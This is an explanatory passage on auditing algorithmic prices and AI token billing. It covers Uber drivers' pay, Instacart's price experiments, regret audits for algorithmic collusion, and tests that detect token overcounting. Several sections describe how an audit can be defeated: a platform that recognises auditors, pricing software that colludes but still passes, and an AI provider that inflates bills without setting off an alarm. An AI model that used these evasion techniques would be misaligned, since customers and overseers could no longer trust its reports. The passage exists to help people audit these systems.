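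| Pay per hour excluding waiting, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's income per hour on trips, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The unchanged mean supports Uber's statement that its cut has remained stable, but drivers can still lose money. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The mean cut is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. The drivers receive £4.50 less than under the old rule, when Uber took 25% of every fare. Binns and colleagues found this kind of pattern, with Uber taking a larger percentage of higher fares and drivers earning less per minute on those trips. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

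An auditor can turn this into a direct test of one-directional exploitation by calculating, for each trip:

driver's gain or loss = pay − 0.75 × fare

In the example, the driver gains £1.50 on the small fare and loses £6 on the large one. Adding up the gains and losses across all trips would show which is greater, without data on Uber's costs. Binns and colleagues' finding about higher fares suggests a net loss. The total would still leave out changes in passengers' fares or the number of trips, and someone would have to decide whether 25% remains the right benchmark.

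The rise in Uber's hourly income is weaker evidence. The first figure covers January 2020 to February 2022 and the second covers March 2023 to October 2024, so inflation explains part of the increase if the figures aren't adjusted for it. Higher fares would also raise Uber's income even if it still kept 25% of every fare.

The results for individual drivers are more worrying. Among 114 drivers with records for every month in the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Their average pay fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. A split this uneven would almost never occur if each driver had an independent, even chance of gaining or losing. But these drivers worked in the same market, so a fall in demand or an influx of new drivers could have lowered pay for most of them at once.

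Binns and colleagues attribute the new variation in Uber's cut to dynamic pricing, because Uber decides how to divide each fare. They do not claim to have isolated the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, which also depends on traffic, passenger demand and the number of drivers. Their sample consists of volunteers from among about 100,000 UK drivers, and those who already had complaints may have been more likely to join.

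They also tested whether pay had become harder to predict. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips did far worse in 2023 than guessing the average. Part of this failure may come from the data, because the meaning of the fare field changed in 2022. A model trained on 2017 trips also explained 79% of the variation in 2023, which would be odd if dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year's trips again worked well, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern.

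The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reported that Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and that Worker Info Exchange had commissioned the study. TaxiPoint, a trade publication, quoted Uber's reply that its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March. That would be about £10,000 each for 100,000 drivers, but the total isn't enough to tell whether hourly pay rose or fell. Shortly before the study appeared, Uber began showing drivers its average cut for each week. Uber subtracts passenger discounts and some fees from its share before calculating this figure, and a weekly average hides what happens on individual trips.

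The audit therefore shows a shift over time against most drivers in the sample, though not on every trip. American records show how much it helps to have an earlier fixed rule for comparison. *FairFare* (2025), a project that pools drivers' data for labour organizers, found that passengers paid an average of $24.71 and that Uber kept 30%. Its data run from 2017 to 2024, and Uber changed its pricing during that period without disclosing when. A single figure for the whole period can't show whether drivers' share fell.

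### Instacart's price tests

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), a joint investigation with Consumer Reports and the media organization More Perfect Union, tested whether the grocery delivery company Instacart charged people different prices for the same goods at the same moment. Instacart had bought Eversight, which makes software for testing prices, in 2022.

*Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation by two of the investigators, describes five tests in September 2025 with 437 volunteers across the United States. In each test, volunteers looked up the same products from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. This rules out most innocent explanations, because a change in the store's costs would affect everyone's price alike. At a Seattle store, some volunteers saw a box of crackers for $3.99 and others saw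 $4.89, a difference of 23%, according to 6abc's *Instacart responds to new report on grocery store price experiments* (2025).

The tests are strong evidence that prices vary between customers, but they can't show that the variation consistently works against customers as a group, because nobody outside the store knows what it would have charged without the experiment. Suppose half the shoppers see $3.99 and half see $4.89. If the normal price is $3.99, the experiment costs shoppers an average of 45 cents a box. If it is $4.44, the gains and losses cancel. If it is $4.89, shoppers as a group save money.

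Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (2025) warned that price differences on Instacart could cost families more than $1,000 a year. A family could lose that much if it kept getting the higher prices, but a family that got random prices would often pay less than its neighbours. An auditor would have to follow the same people over many products and weeks to find out whether some of them repeatedly pay more.

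Even then, some people would get the higher price unusually often by chance. If each of 20 products had two equally likely prices, assigned independently, about 2% of shoppers would get the higher price on 15 or more of them. Among 437 volunteers, that is about nine people. An auditor could accuse the platform of targeting particular shoppers only if clearly more than nine people got the higher price that often, or if the same people kept getting higher prices in a second round.

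According to Quartz, Instacart replied that only 10 retail partners were running tests and compared the tests to those retailers have long run on prices in physical stores. On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the report came out, the company said it was ending the programme. The programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The announcement also followed political pressure and an investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025).

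Instacart's response confirms that the price differences were real, but not that shoppers lost money overall. Retailers can also keep using what they learned after the tests end. If a test showed that customers would still buy the crackers at $4.89, the store could charge everyone that price. Shoppers would be worse off, but an auditor who checked only for price differences would wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

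### When the auditor sees a different price

A platform can defeat an audit by recognizing the auditor. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this by detecting the standard laboratory test and reducing emissions while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. A pricing system could recognize an auditor from a new account with no purchases, a burst of identical requests, or a university internet address.

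A pricing system can treat an auditor's fake accounts differently from regular customers even if no one designed it to deceive. Shops often give new customers a discount, and a profit-seeking system may learn that accounts with no purchase history need lower prices before they buy. Either could make the fake accounts see lower prices than regular customers do, and the auditor would then report that prices were fair.

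An auditor can check whether test accounts see different prices from ordinary customers by comparing customers' receipts with the test accounts' prices for the same products, stores and times. Suppose prices vary by about 10% around their average for reasons unrelated to the account. With 500 receipts and 500 test prices, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.6%, so if customers pay 2% more than the test accounts, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 of each, the standard error is 2%, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

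The Instacart investigators recruited real shoppers, who are harder to single out than newly created accounts. But many of these shoppers looked up the same basket at the same store at the same time, which is unusual, and a platform that wanted to hide its tests could look for such bursts. Auditors can make hiding tests harder by also collecting receipts from purchases that customers made before they knew about the audit.

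Records from the company need checking too. Uber's data came from its own systems, so the audit avoided the problem of fake accounts, but Uber controlled what each field contained. From February 2022 to February 2023, the field labelled "original fare" no longer appeared to match what passengers had paid, so an auditor who trusted the label would have miscalculated Uber's cut of fares for that year. Binns and colleagues noticed the change because commission charges disappeared from the payment records at the same time, and they confirmed with drivers and customers that the later fares were genuine. The change coincided with new payment arrangements after a court ruling, and they do not accuse Uber of using it to mislead them.

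That check works only if people outside the company have their own record of the fare. Uber forbids drivers from asking passengers what they paid, but passengers still have their receipts. An auditor could test the company's data without its cooperation by matching a random sample of those receipts to drivers' payment records.

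## Can a record of prices show that an algorithm is not competing?

A record of prices alone cannot show that an algorithm is not competing, but prices and sales together can show that a seller kept passing up profit. If two neighbouring stations collude at 110p a litre, either could usually earn more that day by undercutting the other, and a competing station would already have done so. Computer scientists call the profit a seller passed up its "regret". A regret audit checks whether a seller is responding as well as it could to its market, whereas the asymmetry tests measure how it responds to rises and falls in cost.

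*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed that regulators require pricing software to pass such an audit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) extended the audit to more kinds of software and examined how it can fail. Both papers treat a seller as competing if it charges the price that is best for itself, given what its rivals and customers are doing. A seller can meet that standard whatever its rivals do, so an auditor can check one seller at a time.

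### Two ways to measure regret

Suppose a shop buys umbrellas for £2 each and knows every morning whether it will rain. Half of all days are rainy.

| Price | Sales on a dry day | Profit on a dry day | Sales on a rainy day | Profit on a rainy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £6 | 50 | £200 | 70 | £280 |
| £8 | 20 | £120 | 60 | £360 |
| £10 | 0 | £0 | 40 | £320 |

The shop charges £6 on dry days, which is its most profitable price. On rainy days it would earn £40 more by charging £8, but it charges £10 because it has an understanding with the shop next door. Its profit averages £260 a day.

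If *c* is the seller's cost and *x*ₜ(*p*) is what it would sell at price *p* in round *t*, its profit in that round is:

*u*ₜ(*p*) = (*p* − *c*) × *x*ₜ(*p*)

Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's actual profit with what it would have earned from the best single price over all *T* rounds:

best-in-hindsight regret = max over *p* of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*ₜ(*p*) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

Here *p*ₜ is the price the seller charged in round *t*. A fixed price of £6 or £8 would have earned the umbrella shop £240 a day, and £10 would have earned it £160. The shop actually made £260, which is £20 more than the best of these fixed prices would have earned, so its regret is −£20 and it passes.

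Calibrated regret, also known as swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)]

The symbol σ stands for a replacement rule, such as "keep £6, but replace £10 with £8". That rule would have raised the average profit to £280, so the shop's calibrated regret is £20 a day.

The auditor doesn't need to know about the weather, because a shop that charges two prices shows that it can tell two kinds of day apart. Calibrated regret measures how well the shop used that knowledge. Both umbrella shops can raise their prices whenever it rains without failing the audit, as long as each picks its best price. Hartline and colleagues argue that no reasonable definition of collusion could forbid such parallel changes, because competing sellers all watch the same demand.

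Their own example works the same way. One seller always charges 0.66. Its rival can recognize customers who are unwilling to pay much, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Charging every customer the same price would not have earned the rival more, whatever the price, so it has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

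In 2025, Hartline and colleagues showed that best-in-hindsight regret is too weak a test of competition even when sellers have no private information. Many common learning programs favour whichever price has earned the most over their whole history, so old results keep influencing them after the market has changed. In the market they construct, a rival uses this to lead such a program into charging high prices for a lasting share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would by competing, yet both have almost no best-in-hindsight regret. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a program with low calibrated regret is harder to mislead because it judges each price only by the rounds in which it charged that price.

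If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks towards zero, the market approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by replacing any of its prices while the others keep pricing as they did. In the two papers, a competitive outcome means this equilibrium, and prices can stay above cost. In their main example, sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 charge competitive prices of about 0.50 and 0.55. These prices are above cost because buyers don't see the two products as identical.

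### What the seller has to record

Posted prices don't show how much a seller sold, or how much it would have sold at another price. The audit therefore needs a transcript with three items for every round:

- the price the seller charged
- the quantity it sold
- the probability that its software gave to each possible price

The auditor doesn't need the software's code, the rivals' prices or the seller's exact cost. Of the three items the auditor does need, a public database such as the UK's Fuel Finder supplies only the first. The seller has to supply the other two, and many sellers may never have recorded the third.

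The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the seller didn't charge. Suppose that on rainy days the umbrella software charges £10 with a probability of 90% and £8 with a probability of 10%. When it charges £8 and sells 60 umbrellas, the auditor divides 60 by 0.1 and records 600 for that price. On the other rainy days, the auditor records zero for £8. The average is 10% of 600, or 60, which is correct. The estimates for single days are far off, so the method needs many days.

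It also fails for a price that the software never charges. The 2024 audit therefore required "full support", meaning that the software had to have some chance of charging each allowed price in every round. A seller could meet this requirement by choosing prices at random in a small share of rounds. With 20 allowed prices and a 0.1% chance for each, that share would be 2%.

The 2025 version drops this requirement, since a seller may have harmless reasons to avoid certain prices, such as preferring £2.99 to £3.00. It measures pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the data. Customers don't buy more when the price goes up, so the auditor assumes an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price that the software might have charged. If there is no such price, the auditor assumes every possible customer would have bought.

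This can make an honest seller look worse than it is. Suppose the umbrella shop charges its best rainy-day price of £8, sometimes tries £10, and never tries £9. The auditor has to assume that it would have sold 60 umbrellas at £9 and made £420, so the shop appears to have passed up £60. If the shop occasionally tried £9 and sold only 50, the auditor would see a profit of £350 at that price, and the apparent regret would disappear. Charging £2.99 and never trying £3.00 matters much less, because it adds at most a penny per unit to the apparent regret.

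### The test and its appetite for data

The pessimistic test has four steps:

1. Estimate sales at every allowed price in every round, using the pessimistic assumption for prices that the software could not have charged.
2. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have raised its estimated profit most, and add up the gains.
3. Repeat the calculation for every plausible cost and keep the lowest regret.
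4. Add a margin for error, and pass the seller if the total is at most twice the target regret, *r*.

With enough data, a seller will probably pass if its pessimistic regret at its true cost is at most *r*, and will probably fail if its regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost. The margin for error prevents a seller from passing just because it kept too few records.

"Enough data" can be an enormous amount. The number of rounds that guarantees these results is:

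*T* = 2 × log(2*k*²/α) × (*k* × highest price/*r*)² × (1/π + 1)²

Here *k* is the number of allowed prices, α is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict, and π is the smallest probability the software gives to any price it might charge. For ten prices with at least a 1% chance each, a target regret of 1% of the highest price, and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 170 billion rounds, or 19 million years for a station that reprices every hour. Even a seller with no estimated regret would need a quarter of that, because with fewer rounds the margin for error alone would exceed the target. Experimenting more often would shorten the record needed, but each experiment at a bad price adds to the seller's regret.

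Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and suggest using the audit in online markets with very frequent sales. If a seller hasn't recorded its probabilities, an auditor can estimate them by pooling prices over a period. This works only if the software changes its behaviour slowly, and no one has yet designed a test for that.

A pass also applies only to the period the transcript covers. Suppose a seller flips a coin to choose between a colluding program and a competing one, and ends up running the competing one. The seller passes, but the 2025 paper proves that no audit of the data alone could reliably measure the regret of the whole coin-flipping scheme.

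An auditor who can query the software could examine what it would do in other situations. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) freeze two sellers' pricing programs and map each pair of prices to the pair that would follow it. If the programs punish price cuts and then return to high prices, many routes on the map pass through the same few price pairs. In tests on Q-learning programs, two measures of this pattern were strongly correlated with the usual profit-based index of collusion. The method doesn't need sales records, but it needs access to both sellers' programs.

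### A colluder that looks honest at a higher cost

The auditor often doesn't know the seller's cost, and this gives a colluding seller a way to pass. Suppose the umbrella shop opens only on rainy days and always charges £10. It sells 40 umbrellas at that price and would sell 60 at £8:

| Cost per umbrella | Profit at £10 | Profit at £8 | Regret from charging £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 (the true cost) | £320 | £360 | £40 |
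| £3 | £280 | £300 | £20 |
| £4 | £240 | £240 | £0 |
| £5 | £200 | £180 | £0 |

If the shop claims any cost above £4, £10 looks like its best price. The test uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret, so the shop passes.

A seller that varies its prices has less room to do this, because one cost has to explain all its prices. If the shop also opened on dry days and charged £6, any cost above about £4.67 would make £6 look too low. Only costs between £4 and £4.67 would clear the shop completely.

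Hartline and colleagues used simulations to test whether software could end up in this position without anyone lying about costs. Two Q-learning programs with true costs of 0.1 and 0.2 set prices against each other for a million rounds in each of 100 runs. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. Each seller earned about 6% or 7% more than it would have by competing.

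When the auditor used the first seller's true cost of 0.1, the seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example limit of 0.006. If the auditor accepted costs as high as 0.3, the estimated regret dropped to about 0.003 and the seller passed. Better estimates of demand would not have solved the problem, because the seller still passed at an assumed cost of 0.25 when regret was calculated from the true demand.

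The simulation also suggests that the official margin for error is far too cautious. The comparison with 0.006 leaves out this margin. With so few experiments in a million rounds, the formula would give a margin more than 100 times the highest price, and every seller would fail. Yet the estimates were accurate enough to distinguish the true cost from the false one.

They address the cost problem by using evidence about the industry to limit which costs the auditor accepts. US antitrust law has "per se" rules, which ban some conduct outright, and a "rule of reason", which considers the circumstances. Passing the audit would be a per se requirement, while a rule-of-reason inquiry would set the range of plausible costs. If the inquiry found that umbrellas cost shops between £1 and £3, the rainy-day shop would have a regret of at least £20 and fail the audit. If the evidence allowed £1 to £5,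 the shop would still pass. Narrowing the range enough may therefore require legal powers like those the CMA used to obtain fuel retailers' accounts.

For software from an outside supplier, Hartline and colleagues also suggest recording the cost that each seller enters. This would catch the simulated sellers, whose programs had the right costs, but not a seller that entered a false cost.

### What does a failed audit prove?

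A seller can have high regret because it is colluding or because it is bad at setting prices. Suppose the umbrella shop charges only £6 on rainy days. It earns £280 instead of £360, so its regret is £80, twice that of the shop that colludes at £10. No cost above zero would make £6 its best price either. The audit would fail this shop even though its mistake saves customers money. An auditor who cares about buyers should check whether the better price was lower or higher than the one the seller charged.

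Hartline notes that an auditor can't distinguish a seller that keeps its price high to encourage others to do the same from one that doesn't know better. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the computer scientist Aaron Roth says that "one way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing programs are readily available, so a seller that wants to make money has no reason to use a bad one. That is a reasonable argument for a rule that applies to future software, but much weaker evidence that a seller who failed the audit had been colluding.

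Roth has another reason for doubt. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) models a market with two sellers. One uses a learning program with low regret. The other never reacts to its rival and picks prices at random using fixed probabilities, mostly high prices with some lower ones. The learner finds that high prices are its best response, and both sellers profit. In the paper's numerical estimates, prices are at least about 74% of the monopoly price.

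The learner would pass the audit, while the other seller would fail. Hartline and colleagues see this as a success, because auditing both sellers would break up the arrangement. Hartline also told Quanta Magazine that the arrangement isn't collusion, since "collusion is a two-way thing". But if the audit covered only software, and a person chose the fixed probabilities, customers would keep paying high prices to a seller that had passed the audit.

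### Can a seller with low regret still exploit buyers?

A seller with low regret can still exploit buyers, because regret measures the profit a seller misses, not the money its customers lose. A monopolist is the simplest case. If the umbrella shop had no rivals and faced the same demand, £8 would be its best rainy-day price, so it could charge four times its cost and have no regret. The audit takes the seller's market as given, including any lack of competition.

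A merger could likewise turn a fail into a pass. In the two-seller example, colluding sellers would charge about 0.60 and 0.66, and each would have regret because it could earn more by undercutting the other. If one company owned both sellers and the audit counted their combined profit, the same prices would pass.

A seller can also pass the test by ignoring what it knows, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge. If the umbrella shop charges £8 every day, it earns an average of £240, and no other fixed price would earn more. It has no regret of either kind, even though a shop that used the forecast would charge customers £6 on dry days.

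Information can also harm buyers when sellers do use it. *Market segmentation through information* (Elliott, Galeotti and Koh, 2021) studied an internet company that gives competing sellers data about their customers, which the sellers use to offer personal discounts. The paper found that under a mild condition, the company can divide up the customers so thoroughly that it monopolizes the market. Each seller would still be choosing its best price given what it knew, so each should pass a regret audit. A later version by Elliott, Galeotti and colleagues, with the same title, found that sharing data can make competition either stronger or weaker.

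Another weakness comes from checking sellers one at a time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions in which bidders use the same AI model, so the random parts of their bids move together. If two bidders each bid evenly between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 0.67 when they bid independently, but only 0.50 when they always bid the same amount. The auction's seller loses a quarter of its revenue, although each bidder's own record looks the same. These bidders have regret, but so do honest bidders whose bids contain random variation. In the paper's simulations, moving together never raised regret above the honest level, so a regret limit that passed the honest bidders would pass these too. The paper does not prove that this always holds.

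In an experiment with 20 real language models, two copies of the same model had a correlation of only 0.053 in the unexplained parts of their bids, compared with almost zero for different models. Comparing bidders can reveal such links in principle, but many innocent bidders are linked too. In 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, an auditor who accepted a 5% false alarm rate could flag only correlations above a threshold that ranged from 0.50 to 0.81.

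For slow price cuts, a regret audit and an asymmetry test can give opposite results:

| Seller | Asymmetry test | Regret audit with known costs |
|---|---|---|
| Two colluding stations that always charge cost plus 30p and reprice daily | Pass | Fail |
| A station that delays price cuts because few customers leave | Fail | Pass |
| A station that always charges cost plus 1p when 5p would earn it more | Pass | Fail |

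An auditor with sales records could use this difference to investigate why a station cuts prices slowly. The station in the earlier example has no regret, because it earned more by waiting after its cost fell. This fits the explanation that drivers don't compare prices. If so many customers had left that an immediate cut would have earned more, the station would have regret, which would point towards collusion or a careless manager.

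An auditor would have to adapt the audit somewhat for petrol, because both papers assume that a seller's cost never changes. The auditor could treat the markup over a published wholesale price as the seller's choice. Then only the seller's remaining costs would have to stay constant.

The length of a round matters too, because pricing software can match a rival's price cut almost at once, as it seems to have done in Germany. If a round lasts a day and a rival matches within minutes, the day's sales already include the rival's response, so the cut looks unprofitable and a station that keeps its price high passes the test. With rounds of a few minutes, the same cut might look profitable, and the station would fail. Hartline and colleagues consider high prices collusive if they depend on fear of a rival's reaction, so the auditor would need rounds short enough to end before the rival reacts.

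## Can customers detect that an AI provider bills in its own favour?

Customers can detect some kinds of overbilling by AI providers, because a bill, unlike a petrol price, has a correct amount. Companies that sell access to language models usually charge a published price per token, the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. The correct charge is that price times the number of tokens, so an auditor doesn't have to estimate the seller's costs or guess what a neutral seller would have charged. The provider counts the tokens, but if the customer sees the whole text and an auditor has access to the model, a statistical test can catch consistent overcounting. However, providers also charge for text they keep hidden, and checking those charges requires evidence the provider doesn't control.

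### How one text can have several token counts

A token can be a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A model writes by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary, which contains both long pieces of text and shorter pieces that spell the same thing. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the answer "Damascus", which a model might write as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but which can also be spelled with four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". If a provider bills by the token, reporting the four-token version doubles the charge for the same answer.

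Revenue from overcounting tokens is almost pure profit, because the provider's computing costs depend on the tokens the model actually generated. This gives providers a reason to overcount, but it isn't evidence that any of them do.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead of by the token. They prove that only prices proportional to the number of characters remove the incentive to misreport how text was split into tokens. "Damascus" has eight letters however it is split, and the customer can count them. A provider's profit would then vary from token to token, but the provider could set the price per character to keep the same average margin. The customer would still have to trust the provider's count of any hidden characters.

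### What a customer can check alone

The simplest check is to compare the bill with the reported tokens multiplied by the published prices. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, did this for ten gateways, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the calculated amount, and the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% more. None charged less, but this is weak evidence that errors systematically favour the seller, since two random errors would both do so a quarter of the time.

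A gateway can pass this check even if its token count is wrong. One of the eight gateways reported 82% more output tokens than OpenAI's own service for almost the same amount of input, but it passed because its bill matched its count. It might have overcounted or used a different model that writes longer answers.

The check can also miss a saving that a gateway doesn't pass on to the customer. Providers often give a discount on input they have recently processed and stored. OpenAI's service counted almost half of the input as stored, but seven of the ten gateways counted none. Lin and colleagues calculated the expected bill at full price for gateways that gave no such discount, so these gateways could still pass the check. They would have kept a saving only if they received the discount themselves.

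### A bet against the provider

Suppose an auditor can work out how many tokens each answer should take on average. An honest provider's counts will sometimes be above that average and sometimes below it. For simplicity, assume that the two are equally likely and every discrepancy is the same size. The auditor starts with an imaginary £1 and repeatedly bets that the next discrepancy will favour the provider. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. The auditor raises an alarm if the stake reaches £20.

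The bet is fair against an honest provider because the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. The average stake over many honest audits therefore stays at £1, however long they run. Since no stake can fall below zero, the average would exceed £1 if more than 5% of the audits reached £20 and stopped there. So an honest provider has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm.

A dishonest provider makes the stake grow:

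| Share of discrepancies that favour the provider | Typical change in the stake per discrepancy | Discrepancies needed to reach £20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2% | Usually never reached |
| 60% | +2% | About 150 |
| 75% | +8% | About 37 |
| 100% | +20% | 17 |

These are averages, and single audits vary a lot. At 60%, roughly one audit in ten would need more than 300 discrepancies.

This is a sequential test, so the auditor can check the result after every answer and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If an auditor instead runs an ordinary test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, they will accuse about 14% of honest providers, not 5%.

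### The test for token billing

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, turned this kind of bet into an audit. Its starting hypothesis is that the provider is honest and reports exactly the tokens the model generated. For each answer, the auditor calculates a discrepancy:

*E* = reported tokens − average number of tokens the model would use for the same text

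new stake = old stake × (1 + *w* × *E*)

Here *w* sets the size of the bet. If *w* is 0.2 and every discrepancy is one token, each discrepancy multiplies the stake by 1.2 or 0.8, as before. Real discrepancies vary in size, and a large overcount raises the stake more than a small one.

The auditor needs an average because even an honest provider's model doesn't always split a text the same way. Suppose a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens nine times out of ten and as four tokens the rest of the time, for an average of 2.2. An honest provider's discrepancy is then −0.2 nine times out of ten and +1.8 the rest of the time, which averages zero. If the provider always reported four tokens, the discrepancy would be +1.8 every time. With *w* at 0.1, the stake would grow by 18% per answer and pass 20 times its starting value on the nineteenth answer.

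To estimate the average, the auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, which are the chances it gives each possible token at each step. The auditor makes the model write the same text several times and blocks any token that would change the wording. This restriction makes some ways of splitting the text into tokens come up too often, so the auditor weights each split by how likely the unrestricted model was to produce it. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that their version of this estimate is correct on average.

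If the auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 1/α times its starting value, the chance of ever accusing an honest provider is at most α. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20 times the starting stake. This guarantee holds if *w* is small enough that an honest provider's discrepancies can never make the stake negative.

Tests of the audit used simulated providers with three small open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Ministral-8B. For each model, 150 audits of an honest provider, with up to 100 answers per audit, produced no false alarms, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 2%. The audit detected the dishonest providers, which added at most about three tokens per answer, after fewer than about 70 answers. The more tokens a provider added, the sooner the audit detected it.

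These models were told to answer briefly, so one extra token was a larger share of the bill than it would be in a long answer. The experiments also didn't include any real company. But the method works on old bills. If customers save their answers and token counts, a provider can't escape detection by behaving well only once an audit begins, as a platform that recognizes auditors could. An alarm shows consistent overcounting, which might be deliberate or a software error.

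### Unknown tokenizers and hidden text

An auditor can download an open model and calculate its next-token probabilities. Artola Velasco and colleagues found that the test still worked when the provider ran a compressed version of the auditor's model. If the model is proprietary, the auditor needs the provider to grant access or a regulator to require it. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to a rule in the EU's AI Act that gives authorities access to source code. But that rule covers high-risk systems and applies only after other checks have proved insufficient, so it may not help with an ordinary billing dispute.

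Without this access, customers may depend on the provider even to count text they can see. Providers can change the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to Anthropic, the same prompt produces roughly 30% more tokens on its Claude Fable and Mythos models than on models before Claude Opus 4.7, which introduced a new tokenizer. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) reported that the company disclosed the change when it released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, giving a range of no increase to 35%. At the same price per token, a 30% higher count makes the same text cost 30% more. An audit for misreporting would find nothing wrong, because the provider counts correctly with its new tokenizer.

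Customers can compare the two counts with Anthropic's free counting tool, but Anthropic's *Token counting* calls the result an estimate that may differ slightly from the actual number. An independent tokenizer provides another check. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* compared Anthropic's counts with those from OpenRouter's own fixed tokenizer and found an increase of 32–45%. This figure is rough because the texts before and after the change were not identical. Such a comparison can show that the provider's unit has changed, but not whether a particular bill is right.

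Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers often show the customer only the answer or a short summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that reasoning tokens are "billed as output tokens", and a similar one from Google. In the paper's example, an answer of a few hundred tokens came with 2,624 hidden ones. The betting test can't check hidden tokens, because the auditor needs to see the text to estimate how many tokens it should take.

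Researchers have proposed two ways to check bills for hidden reasoning. *Predictive Auditing* estimates the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and answer, and flags bills far from the estimate. In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider instead submits a sealed set of numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens. An auditor opens a sample to check the count and whether the hidden text is relevant to the answer. This method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in experiments, but it relies on the provider to supply the fingerprints.

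### Why existing audits can fail

In May 2026, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider could defeat both of these methods and the betting test. Even with the full text visible, their simulated provider overcharged by about 50% without setting off an alarm. They found that all three audits share two weaknesses: each checks something related to the token count instead of the count itself, and each relies on evidence that the provider at least partly controls.

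This makes passing the betting test much less reassuring than the original experiments suggested. The guarantee on false alarms still holds when its conditions are met, so an alarm remains strong evidence of overcounting.

The strongest remedy that Hoque and colleagues propose is to count tokens in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't alter the program running inside it. A meter there could count the tokens in each answer without interference from the provider and sign a receipt. That would verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the receipt would show how many tokens passed through the meter, but not that the model generated them while answering the question.

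Establishing that would require the protected hardware to certify the model's run as well, or the provider to supply a cryptographic proof that the computation took place. A trusted third party could also rerun the request if it had access to the model. Hoque and colleagues did not build these systems, and they warn that they would require extra computation and trust in hardware makers.

They also suggest making the existing audits harder to prepare for by keeping the alarm threshold secret, using data that didn't come from the provider, or choosing the scoring method after the provider has submitted its evidence. The last of these reduced the share of fabricated evidence that passed Sun and colleagues' audit from 73% to at most 28%. A false bill can still pass if it looks plausible enough.

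### Bills with receipts

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a prototype auditing system for AI agents, which may make many model calls through a broker to complete one request. Whenever a call passes from one company to the next, both sign a record of it. An auditor then checks that each call the provider accepted matches exactly one charge. If a broker bills one call twice and leaves out the record of another, the provider can submit its own copy.

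The provider uses protected hardware or a cryptographic proof to show that the token counts are right. Proofs are slow to produce, so the provider can seal the details of each computation in its receipt and prove them only if an auditor selects that bill. If auditors select 1% of bills at random, the provider does, on average, 1% of the work of proving them all. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut verification time during the request from 1.20 seconds to less than 0.01 seconds.

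With signed receipts, the system handled 94–107% as many requests as an ordinary service. But a signature alone shows only what the provider reported, so these figures don't include the overhead of proving that the count is correct. The system also works only if the provider cooperates, and it can't show whether the agent made more calls than necessary.

### Correct counts for needlessly long answers

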